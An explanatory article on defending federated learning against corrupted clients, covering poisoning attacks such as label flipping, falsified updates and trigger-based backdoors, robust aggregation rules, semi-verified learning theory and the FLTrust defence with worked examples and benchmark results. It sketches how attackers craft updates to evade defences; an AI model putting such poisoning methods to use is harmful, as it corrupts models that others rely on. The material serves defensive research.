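# Defending federated learning with trusted clients or verified data, and why that trust is hard to secure

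## How corrupted clients damage a federated model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes, which a central server combines. Google introduced the method and uses it to predict the next word in its keyboard app, Gboard. Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. The clients may be up to a billion phones, or a few dozen hospitals or banks.

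The server cannot check the clients' data because it never sees them. A client may train on faulty records or send a model update that it fabricated without training. Researchers have proposed many defences, and one family judges clients' updates against a reference that the server's operator believes to be sound, such as a small set of examples that people have checked. The value of these defences depends on how much damage a bad client could do without them and on whether anyone can ensure that the reference is sound.

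### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client trains the model for a few passes over its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the parameters it ended with and those it received. The server combines the updates into one using a formula called the aggregation rule, adds the result to the model and starts the next round.

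The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg, an average in which clients with more data count for more. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write it as

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \Delta_{i,t}, \qquad w_i = \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} |D_j|}$$

where $G_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the update from client $i$, $K$ is the number of clients in the round and $|D_i|$ is the number of examples client $i$ holds.

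Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data are training a single parameter. Nine of them propose to raise it by 0.10, and the tenth sends an update of −1.90. The average is −0.10, so the parameter falls by as much as the nine proposed to raise it. The averaging formula doesn't limit what a client may send, so the tenth client can move the average to any value. It can also exploit the weights. If the server can't verify the dataset sizes that clients report, the tenth client can claim as many examples as the other nine together. Its weight then rises from one tenth to one half, and an update of −0.30 is enough to produce the same average.

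### From faulty sensors to backdoors

A client can be corrupted, meaning its data or updates are wrong, without any attacker being involved. Errors from a noisy sensor scatter in many directions, so they tend to partly cancel when the server averages over many clients. Systematic mislabelling is worse because averaging does not remove it. For example, a clinic that regularly records one disease as another pushes the model in the same direction every round.

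In label flipping, an attacker deliberately replaces the correct labels of training examples with wrong ones. *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes variants that pick the wrong label at random, always use one chosen label, or reverse the order of the labels, so that among the ten digits 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. The client's software then trains on the altered data as usual, which restricts the attacker somewhat because some gradients cannot be produced by any training data. *Back to the Drawing Board*, by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), gives the example of the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of training data can make it 50.

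An attacker who controls the client's software has no such limit and can falsify the update itself, which makes this the strongest kind of malicious client. Crude attacks send random noise or an honest update with its sign reversed. Subtler attacks imitate honest updates. "A Little Is Enough" estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, then shifts the mean by a small multiple of the standard deviation. The MinMax attack moves its update as far off course as possible while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

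Both label flipping and falsified updates can make the model worse in general. A backdoor is narrower and makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. For instance, a self-driving car would read a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. Several malicious clients can also split the trigger, each training on one fragment of the pattern, so that only the whole pattern later sets off the behaviour.

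### Why comparing clients with one another is not enough

In the ten-client example, the false update is easy to spot because it lies far from the other nine. Three well-known aggregation rules rely on false updates standing out like this and use no outside reference. Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and adopts the one with the lowest score. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle proposed value for each parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the proposed values for each parameter, drops a fixed share at both ends and averages the rest. All three give +0.10 for the ten updates above.

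They give it only because most of the clients are honest. If six of the ten send −0.10, the median is −0.10 and the four honest clients are the outliers. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that a malicious majority defines the dominant behaviour the server observes, so any defence that relies on the structure of the majority must assume fewer than half the clients are malicious. The exact bound depends on the defence. For $n$ updates, of which $f$ are malicious, Zhang and colleagues list $2f+1<n$ for the median and the trimmed mean and $2f+2<n$ for Krum. With ten clients, the median can therefore tolerate four malicious ones and Krum three.

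Even an honest majority does not guarantee a sound model, because honest clients' data differ. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's dataset looks like a random draw from one common pool. Real users' data are usually non-IID. Chen and colleagues distinguish differences in labels, features, quality and quantity, and hospitals show all four. A large hospital has more patients than a small one and tends to misdiagnose fewer of them, and people with different diseases go to different hospitals.

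Suppose two hospitals out of ten treat a rare disease that the other eight never see. For some parameter, the eight propose −0.02 and the two propose +0.50. The plain average is +0.084. The median is −0.02, and so is the trimmed mean if it drops two values at each end. Krum would also select an update from one of the eight. All three rules discard the two hospitals' contribution, even though nobody has attacked the model.

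In practice, the loss of accuracy varies considerably between rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that plain averaging over a population of 1,000 clients reached 86.6% accuracy on non-IID data from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The trimmed mean matched it and the median reached 84.2%, but Krum, which keeps one update and discards the others, reached only 46.9%.

*GuardFed* (2025) describes how natural differences among honest clients also mask malicious updates, especially when the attacker keeps the changes small. MinMax exploits these differences by design, since it lets malicious updates deviate as far as honest clients' updates differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues ran it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with clients sending one gradient step per round. Accuracy averaged over the defences was 87.2% with IID data and 27.6% with non-IID data.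 On CIFAR-10 with several local steps, the averages were 73.9% and 71.7%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

These rules can only compare updates with one another. Other defences use a trust anchor, which is the data, client or period of training that a defence assumes to be sound and judges the rest against. The server can hold a small clean dataset of its own, called the root dataset. It can rely on a few trusted clients and use their updates or test results as the standard. Or it can assume that some period of training is free of corruption, learn from it what normal updates look like, and flag later updates that differ.

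One result in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues supports the use of verified data. Against falsified updates on non-IID data, FLTrust, a defence that relies on a clean server dataset, kept an average accuracy of about 80%, while the next best defence managed around 66%. FLTrust also needs no bound on the number of malicious clients, since it does not rely on a majority vote among clients. But the server's data in that benchmark followed the same distribution as the clients' data, and securing such data is much of the difficulty for a real operator.

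### How researchers measure a defence

Most tests report the model's accuracy on held-out examples, or equivalently its test error, with and without the attack. This measure is nearly useless for backdoors. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Zhang and colleagues, a standard backdoor lowered average accuracy only from 71.2% to 69.7%, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on 74.2% of inputs carrying the trigger. This last percentage is called the attack success rate, or backdoor success rate, and a test of backdoor defences needs to report it alongside accuracy. Chen and colleagues average the success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, because some backdoors succeed in the final round and fail in those just before it.

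The third number to look for is the share of malicious clients, without which the other two mean little. The difficulty of the test also matters. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that around 30% used only MNIST and 40% relied on simplistic attacks, such as random noise and label flipping. About half used IID data, and only 4% reported how the model performed for individual clients, which would show whether an honest minority was losing out. The choice of dataset alone can determine whether a defence appears to work. The reviewers found that, with 20% of clients malicious, an attack on the trimmed mean reduced accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

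The evidence on simplistic attacks is more mixed than the review suggests. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, random noise and reversed signs were among the most damaging attacks when averaged over all defences, reducing CIFAR-10 accuracy to 50.3% and 54.2%, compared with 70.1% under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Several defences that look for subtle outliers cannot protect against a very large one. A crude attack can therefore be a fair test of some defences but too easy for others, and Khan and colleagues make a stronger case when they ask for attacks fitted to the defence being tested.

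### How many clients can an attacker control?

Many of these experiments assume that 20 to 50% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that such shares are unrealistic for deployed systems. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million devices. To falsify updates, an attacker must buy and break into phones or rent a botnet, then keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. The researchers put the realistic ceiling at 0.1% of clients for corrupted data and 0.01% for falsified updates. At those shares, the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with corrupted data and to 82.9% with falsified updates. Capping the length of each update, which takes very little computation, kept the loss to about one percentage point or less.

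They attribute this to the server selecting so few clients per round that many rounds contain no malicious client. That seems right, but their measure is lenient. They record the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that trains well and then collapses is still scored on its peak. They also left out backdoors.

Later work gives higher estimates of the share of clients an attacker could control, but no agreed figure. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept a figure below 1% where the attacker must take over real devices. They point out, however, that some systems let anyone register, so an attacker can run many fake clients as phone emulators on one machine, and shares above 10% become plausible. An attacker can also mix the two approaches by taking over a few real clients and using their data to generate convincing data for many fake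 ones. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise calls 10% realistic, citing botnets and fake accounts.

Chen and colleagues (March 2026) take 1 to 10% as the practical range for the share of corrupted clients and insist that the server choose clients at random. If it draws 10 clients out of 100 each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of the ten. They also calculate that a client has only a 0.001% chance of being selected in five consecutive rounds. That figure applies to one given client, but an attacker with ten of the 100 clients would have at least one selected in about two rounds out of three, and one is enough against a plain average. In their experiments, backdoors became erratic under these conditions, particularly on tabular data, but several still worked well on images and text.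 They publish no results for attacks on general accuracy, so their findings do not test the 2022 claim directly. Whether that claim holds matters in practice, because only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms they surveyed listed any robust aggregation rule among their security features.

All of these estimates are based on the cost of an attack, so they don't apply to accidental corruption, which happens without anyone paying for it. They also fit phone apps better than small federations. For federations of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professional maintenance to keep attackers out. That is reasonable for attacks, but in a group of ten hospitals, a single one with a miscalibrated scanner makes the corrupted share 10%.

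## What a small trusted sample makes possible

Suppose 90 clients each report an estimate of the same number, and honest estimates carry random noise of about 1. The reports fall into three equal groups, around 0, 5 and 10, and only one group is honest. No formula applied to the 90 reports can identify the honest group, because the reports would look the same whichever group it was. Any rule that picks one group would therefore be wrong in two of the three cases. The mean and the median are both near 5, which is correct only if the middle group is honest.

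If the server also has one verified sample, a data point known to come from the distribution the model is meant to learn, it can choose the group whose centre is nearest to that sample. If the true value is 0, it chooses the wrong group only when the sample's noise exceeds 2.5, which happens about 0.6% of the time if the noise follows a normal distribution. The server uses the sample only to choose a group, then averages that group's 30 reports, which gives a typical error of about 0.18. The verified sample alone would give an error of about 1, and the server would need 30 verified samples to match 0.18 without the clients.

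A careful attacker can cancel this gain by placing fake groups near the honest one. If the honest group is at 0 and the fake groups are at −2 and 2, using the verified sample to choose a group selects a fake one about 32% of the time. The typical error is then 1.1, slightly worse than using the verified sample alone. But the attacker also gives up most of the damage, because a wrong choice now produces an error of only 2. The attacker can either keep the fake data close to the honest data, where it does little harm, or move it away, where it forms a separate group that a few verified points can rule out.

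### Short lists and verified points

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) develops a general theory of this trade-off. It considers $n$ data points, of which a fraction $\alpha$ are real, meaning drawn from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including points an attacker chose after seeing the real ones. When $\alpha$ is one half or less, no method can guarantee a single correct answer, so the paper defines two weaker goals that are still achievable.

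In list-decodable learning, the algorithm outputs a short list of answers instead of one. A problem is $(m, \epsilon)$ list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most $m$ answers, with at least one guaranteed to be within $\epsilon$ of the truth. For the 90 clients, the list would be 0, 5 and 10. In the semi-verified model, the algorithm must still output a single answer, but it also receives $k$ verified points that are guaranteed to come from the same distribution as the real data, where $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

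A solution to either problem gives a solution to the other. About $\log m$ verified points should be enough to choose from a list of $m$ answers. Conversely, if a method works with $k$ verified points, one can draw about $(1/\alpha)^k$ random groups of $k$ points from the untrusted data and run the method on each group as if it were verified. At least one group is likely to contain only real points, so the results form a valid list.

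Their guarantee for estimating a mean is the one closest to federated learning, where the server's task in each round is to estimate the average honest update. Let $\mu$ be the true mean of the real data in $d$ dimensions, and suppose the variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If $n \ge d/\alpha$, then with high probability the algorithm outputs $m = O(1/\alpha)$ candidates $\hat\mu_1, \dots, \hat\mu_m$ such that

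$$\min_{j} \|\hat\mu_j - \mu\|_2 \le O\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}\right)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. If at least 51% of the data are real, the list needs only one entry.

The error does not grow with the number of dimensions, which makes the result useful for large models. In a million dimensions, a single real point typically lies about 1,000$\sigma$ from the mean, because small deviations in each direction add up. When 10% of the data is real, the bound above is about 5.5$\sigma$ times the hidden constant.

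The algorithm builds the list from the untrusted data alone. It gives every data point its own estimate of the answer and solves for all the estimates together, with a penalty that pulls them into a small ellipse. A bad point can then affect the good points' estimates only by stretching the ellipse. For each point, the algorithm checks whether some average of at least $\alpha n/2$ of the estimates fits nearly as well as the point's own. Good points tend to pass because many others resemble them. The algorithm reduces the weight of points that the average fits badly and repeats the process until the ellipse is small enough. It then clusters the estimates and adds one candidate per cluster to the list.

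The server uses the verified points only to choose among the candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard test. To compare two candidates that are well apart, the server projects the verified points onto the line joining them, and the candidate on the same side of the midpoint as the points' average wins. The server keeps a candidate that wins all its comparisons. Only the noise along each line matters, so the choice doesn't get harder as the number of dimensions grows. For normally distributed data, the chance of a mistake in one comparison shrinks exponentially with the number of verified points, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and roughly doubles when the list goes from 10 candidates to 100.

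Charikar and colleagues also prove a theorem for training models directly, provided the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The untrusted data narrow the possible parameters to a small ellipse, and for some losses a single verified point is then enough to pick a good model from it. But Charikar and colleagues note that the bound is essentially vacuous for linear classification, because a model with all its parameters at zero already meets it. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

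Estimating the mean update in each round avoids the convexity problem but requires $n \ge d/\alpha$. If each client's update counts as one data point, a model with a million parameters and 10% honest clients would need ten million updates in a single round, while a federation of ten hospitals would supply only ten.

### Using verified data only where clients disagree

Zhao and Wan (2023) apply the semi-verified model to federated training in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. Each data point is a client's gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and any number of clients may be malicious. They calculate that the error of earlier methods with a clean dataset scales as $\sqrt{d/N_A}$, where $N_A$ is the number of clean examples. Training on the clean data alone gives about the same rate, so those methods'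 guarantees imply very little benefit from using the clients' gradients.

Their own method skips the list. Malicious gradients that pull hard in some direction widen the spread of the gradients along it, so the algorithm looks for directions with unusually wide spread and removes gradients at random, with the most extreme the likeliest to go. It stops when wide disagreement remains in fewer than a preset number of directions. The final estimate is

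$$\hat\mu = P\,\mu(A) + (I - P)\,\mu(S)$$

where $P$ projects onto the disputed directions, $\mu(A)$ is the mean from the clean data and $\mu(S)$ is the mean of the remaining client gradients. If 20 directions out of a million are in dispute, the clean data have to settle 20 numbers and the clients supply the rest.

The proof holds only if the attacker doesn't know the clean data, and a simple attack shows why. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the clean data happen to average 0.8. An attacker who knows this can reflect half of the honest reports about 0.8, creating a second group centred on 1.6. Both groups have the same shape and are 0.8 from the clean average, so the clean data give no reason to prefer either. Zhao and Wan consider secrecy realistic because a small clean dataset can come from a source the attacker doesn't see. Secrecy may be harder to maintain over many rounds, since each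 model the server sends depends partly on the clean data.

### When almost none of the data are real

The share of real data can be extremely small if each source contributes several pieces of information. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) consider $n$ items, each with a true yes-or-no value. Each rater judges $r$ items chosen at random, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are good, with a chance $p$ of error on each item. Nearly all the true values are recoverable from the ratings and a fixed number of verified values if

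$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

With ten items per rater and no errors by good raters, a share of good raters slightly above one in 1,024 is enough. If good raters err 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about one in 357.

The argument is simplest when good raters make no errors. Ten items have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. For any ten items, the good raters alone supply the correct pattern more than 1/1,024 of the time, so the learner can rule out every pattern that is no more common than that. The shares of all the patterns add up to one, so at least one pattern can always be ruled out. Doing this for every set of ten items leaves only a limited number of substantially different answer sheets, however many items there are, and the learner uses the verified values to choose among them. If the good raters supply the correct pattern exactly 1/1,024 of the time, the bad raters can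 make all patterns equally common, and the ratings then contain no information.

The method needs too much data to be practical. If each rater judges $r$ of $n$ items, it needs on the order of $n^r$ raters, or $10^{20}$ when each rater judges ten of 100 items. The number of verified values doesn't grow with $n$, but for the fast version of the algorithm it includes a factor of $2^{2r}$, about a million when $r$ is ten.

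Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, obtain a more practical result for crowd workers who label examples. Even if 80% of the workers are adversarial, the learner needs to ask an always-correct expert only a fixed number of questions, provided the other workers rarely err. When more workers agree on a label than the adversarial workers could reach alone, the majority must be right. When agreement is lower, the learner asks the expert and drops the workers who answered wrongly, who are a sizeable share whichever side was correct. The method relies on showing the same example to many workers, which a federated server cannot do with its clients' private records.

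In Meister and Valiant's main example, a company wants to know what students think of its products, but its ratings come from all kinds of customers and don't record who is a student. The company pays some students to rate a few products, and the algorithm uses those ratings to extract the students' preferences from the mixed data. It treats the other customers as the corrupted majority, although they have done nothing wrong, because the verified data alone determine which ratings count as real. Similarly, a federated learning server that verifies data from only one type of client would recover the right model for that type but treat other honest clients as corrupted.

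### How accurate the answer can be

With a list of moderate length, the error cannot fall below a certain level however much data there are. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, that level is of the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$. The 2025 paper by Chen, Compton and colleagues shows that a longer list allows any accuracy. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the list needs

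$$L = \exp\left(\Theta\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\epsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

candidates, where $\Theta$ means that this is both sufficient and necessary up to a constant in the exponent. Choosing among them takes about $\log L/\epsilon^2$ verified points.

With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, the list has about $10^{83}$ candidates, but about 19,000 verified points are enough to choose from it. In a million dimensions, reaching the same error with verified points alone would take about 100 million of them. Below about 190 dimensions, the list does not reduce the number of verified points needed. The algorithm's running time grows as $d$ raised to a multiple of $\log L$, so no computer could run this example. The theorem shows how much information the data contain, but a usable method for models of this size would need other ideas.

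They also report an open question, which is how accurate the best possible method would be for given amounts of verified and untrusted data. It comes from Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, who give each data point $i$ its own known probability $\lambda_i$ of being corrupted. Semi-verified learning is the special case in which a few points have probability 0 and the rest have one close to 1. For data confined to a ball of radius $r$, they prove that the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is, up to a constant,

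$$r^2 \min_{t}\left(\frac{1}{N(t)} + t^2\right)$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of points whose corruption probability is at most $t$. The best strategy is therefore to choose a cut-off and ignore everything above it. Suppose the radius is 1 and a server has 100 verified points and 10,000 others. If the others have a 30% chance of corruption, using them gives about 0.09, against 0.01 from the verified points alone, so the server should throw them away. At a 5% chance, using them brings the figure down to about 0.003.

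This seems to contradict the results in which mostly corrupted data were useful, but those results concern high-dimensional data with far fewer verified points than dimensions, where the theory is incomplete. For normally distributed data in $d$ dimensions, the error that Chaudhuri and colleagues can achieve is up to $\sqrt{d}$ times the error they prove unavoidable, and $\sqrt{d}$ is 1,000 for a million parameters. They suggest that weighting points individually, instead of applying a cut-off, might close the gap. Until someone settles this, there is no general rule for whether a server with a few hundred verified examples should keep heavily corrupted clients.

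### Weighting each source by its distance from trusted data

The methods for estimating a mean treat the data as one pool, but in federated learning each contribution is linked to the client that sent it. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) uses this link to give each source a weight. The learner compares every source with a root dataset and may also train on that dataset as one more source.

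They measure how far source $i$ is from the target by its discrepancy:

$$d_{\mathcal H}(D_i, D_T) = \sup_{h \in \mathcal H} |\epsilon_i(h) - \epsilon_T(h)|$$

Here $D_i$ is the source's distribution, $D_T$ is the target distribution, $\mathcal H$ is the set of models under consideration, and $\epsilon_i(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the expected losses of model $h$ on the two distributions. The discrepancy is large if some model in $\mathcal H$ does well on one distribution and badly on the other. It ignores differences that would not affect any model in the set.

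Let $w_i$ be the weight of source $i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $\hat h_w$ be the model that minimises the weighted training loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\epsilon_T(\hat h_w) \le \epsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sum_i w_i \mathcal R_i(\mathcal H) + 2\sum_i w_i\, d_{\mathcal H}(D_i, D_T) + 6\sqrt{\frac{M^2\log(4/\delta)}{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $h_T^*$ is the best model in the set, $m_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$ and $M$ is the largest possible loss. In words, the trained model's loss on the target exceeds the best possible loss by at most three amounts. The term with $\mathcal R_i$ reflects how easily the models can fit random noise. The next is the weighted average discrepancy, which rises when the learner relies on unsuitable sources, and the last is sampling error, which rises when it relies on too few examples.

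The weights have little effect on the noise-fitting term, so the algorithm ignores it. It estimates each discrepancy from the source's data and the root dataset, then chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\, d_{\mathcal H}(S_i, S_T) + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $S_i$ and $S_T$ are the actual samples and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Consider two sources with 100 examples each and discrepancies of 0.1 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the better source gets all the weight. With $\lambda = 10$, it gets about 65% and the other 35%. As $\lambda$ grows further, the weights approach each source's share of the examples, which is how FedAvg sets them. The learner picks $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the root dataset, repeatedly training with part of it held out and testing on that part.

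In one experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of 957 Amazon products. Each product in turn was the target, with 100 of its reviews as the root dataset and 100 reviews from every other product as untrusted sources. Their method had an average error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the root dataset alone and 31.2% for training on all the data pooled. The component-wise median of separately trained models had an error of 32.9%. The gain over the root dataset alone is consistent but small, given that the other products supplied more than 95,000 labelled reviews.

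The other experiment used photographs of animals, with a separate task for each of 85 attributes such as "black". The 59 sources and the root dataset each contained 500 images. The researchers corrupted between none and all of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. With 40 sources corrupted, their method clearly beat the component-wise median in 472 of 510 comparisons and training on the root dataset alone in 475, and it tied in the rest. With all 59 corrupted, it matched training on the root dataset alone, which is the best any method could do. Across about 25,000 comparisons with seven alternatives, it was clearly worse only once.

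These tests favoured the method. The root datasets were random draws from the same pool as the test data, and nobody designed the corruption to defeat the weights. All the models were also linear, which matters because of how the algorithm estimates the discrepancy between two datasets. It flips the labels of one and trains a model on both, to find a model that is right about one dataset and wrong about the other. A large neural network can memorise almost any labels, so it could probably achieve this for every source, and the weights would then not distinguish honest sources from corrupted ones.

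The bound also scores each source separately, which penalises honest clients with specialised data. Two hospitals that treat different diseases may each have a high discrepancy from the target even if their combined data matches it exactly. Some later methods learn client weights without a root dataset, by comparing clients with one another.

None of this requires clients to reveal their data. If the server shares the root dataset, each client can compute its own discrepancy. A malicious client could report zero, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest running the calculation in trusted hardware. Sharing the dataset also gives up the secrecy that Zhao and Wan's proof requires. The server can instead keep the dataset and ask each client for a series of gradients, but a client that falsifies updates can falsify these too. The theorem covers sources with bad data, but not a client that presents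 good data while its weight is being set and then trains on something else.

### Verified points from the wrong distribution

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the verified data are correct and represent the target. Charikar and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of the semi-verified model. Konstantinov and Lampert assume that the root dataset is a random sample from $D_T$, and Zeng and Shen assume that their expert never errs. The convergence bound for FLTrust also assumes that the root dataset follows the same distribution as the clients' data.

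Modest bias in the verified data can reverse this result. In the example with 90 clients, suppose the honest group is at 0 and the fake group is at 5, but the operator collected the verified data from an unusual population, so the samples scatter around 3. With one verified sample, the server now picks the fake group about 69% of the time. Collecting more data of the same kind makes this error more likely, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. With an average of ten samples, the server picks the fake group 94% of the time.

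Konstantinov and Lampert's bound shows how much such an error can weaken the guarantee on the model's loss. If the root dataset comes from some other distribution $D_R$, the theorem limits the model's loss on $D_R$. Any model's loss on the true target $D_T$ can differ from its loss on $D_R$ by up to $d_{\mathcal H}(D_R, D_T)$, so a guarantee for the target must add this amount twice, once for the trained model and once for the best possible model it is compared with. More clients or a larger root dataset from the same source would not reduce the added term. The operator can't measure it either, because estimating it requires a sample from the true target, and an operator who had one would use it as the root dataset.

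## Comparing each update with one computed on trusted data

A server can also train the current model on a root dataset of clean examples, as a client would, and check whether each client's update points in a similar direction to its own. Honest clients all reduce the same kind of loss, so training on clean data from similar sources should change the model in similar ways. This method doesn't require estimating distances between distributions.

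*ByGARS* (2020) scores clients with such a comparison and tests it with one honest client and seven attackers. The comparison is meant to work because two gradients computed on similar data probably form a small angle while the model is still far from its optimum. Near the optimum, the part the gradients share shrinks but the sampling noise doesn't, so the angle is less informative. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) also controls the length of each update, and later papers regularly use its method as a baseline.

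### One round of FLTrust

The server's operator first collects the root dataset, $D_0$. Cao and colleagues use 100 examples in most tests, few enough for staff to label by hand. They cite Google, whose employees typed on Gboard to produce clean data for next-word prediction.

In each round, the server sends out the current model $w$. Client $i$ trains it on its own data and returns the update $g_i$. Meanwhile, the server runs the same number of training steps on $D_0$ and obtains its own update, $g_0$. It then gives each client a trust score:

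$$s_i = \max(0, c_i), \qquad c_i = \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An update at 90 degrees or more to the server's gets a score of zero, which excludes it from the round.

The score depends only on direction, so an attacker could still send a huge update that points roughly the right way. To prevent this, the server rescales every update to the length of its own:

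$$\bar g_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$$

This also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so lengthening them dilutes the malicious ones. The server then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by score, and moves the model by the result times a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$g = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$$

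The server uses its own update to compute the scores and set the common length, but doesn't include it in the average. It also doesn't weight updates by the clients' dataset sizes so, unlike under FedAvg, a client gains nothing by claiming more examples than it has. Clients do no extra work, and the server's extra computation is roughly what training one more client would take.

### A worked example

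Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is $g_0 = (1, 0)$. Two honest and two malicious clients send updates:

| Client | Update | Cosine with $g_0$ | Score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (1.2, −0.9) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Malicious | (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Malicious | (6, 8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

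The plain mean of the four updates is (−0.5, 1.925). It lowers the first parameter, although both honest clients proposed to raise it, and raises the second by more than three times what any honest client proposed. FLTrust instead gives

$$g = \frac{0.8\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 0.8\,(0.8,\,-0.6) + 0.6\,(0.6,\,0.8)}{0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6} \approx (0.745,\ 0.218)$$

The first malicious update has no effect. The second is shortened, but it still gets 27% of the total weight because it partly aligns with the server's update. This is slightly more than the 25% it had in the plain mean, because the first no longer counts. The two honest clients alone would have produced (0.8, 0), so the second malicious update turns the result by about 16 degrees.

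As long as at least one score is positive, two limits hold whatever the clients send. The combined update is never longer than $g_0$, because it is an average of vectors of that length. It also moves the model at least partly in the direction of $g_0$, because every update with a positive score does. Within these limits, a large group of malicious clients can still change the direction of the combined update considerably. If 20 of them sent (6, 8) alongside the two honest clients, the result would be about (0.62, 0.71). The model would then move further along the second parameter, where the honest clients' updates nearly cancel, than along the first.

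### Results in the original tests

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets. Two were versions of MNIST, one split evenly among the clients (MNIST-0.1) and one non-IID (MNIST-0.5). In MNIST-0.5, half of each digit's images went to that digit's own group of clients, and the other groups shared the rest. The other four datasets were Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, images of colorectal cancer tissue, and motion-sensor data from the phones of 30 people.

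The experiments usually had 100 clients, but those on tissue images had 40 and those on phone data had one per person. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious and the root dataset had 100 examples, drawn at random from the same data as the clients' examples. Every client made one training step in every round.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. In the Trim attack, malicious clients send updates that push the trimmed mean or median as far as possible in the wrong direction. In the backdoor attack, they train on images with a trigger and multiply their updates by the number of clients.

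| Aggregation rule | Error, no attack | Error, Trim attack | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.16 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Krum | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| FLTrust | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

FLTrust lowered accuracy by two percentage points when nobody attacked and by another two under the Trim attack. Krum also resisted both attacks, but its model was wrong more than half the time even without them. Results were similar on the other datasets. Attacks on general accuracy never raised FLTrust's error more than 0.04 above FedAvg's error without an attack, and the backdoor succeeded at most 3% of the time.

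Cao and colleagues also optimised an attack against FLTrust, giving the attacker full knowledge of the system. With 20% of clients malicious, this attack did no more damage than the Trim attack on any of the datasets. FLTrust's error stayed close to that of FedAvg without an attack when 40 to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

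FLTrust also outperformed the older rules in later tests by other researchers, such as the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, but its accuracy can drop more than it did in the earlier tests. *Cost-TrustFL* (2025) compares several rules on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 90 clients, 30% of them malicious. FLTrust's accuracy was 90.5% without an attack and between 79.2% and 84.5% under four attacks, while FedAvg's fell as low as 32.8%.

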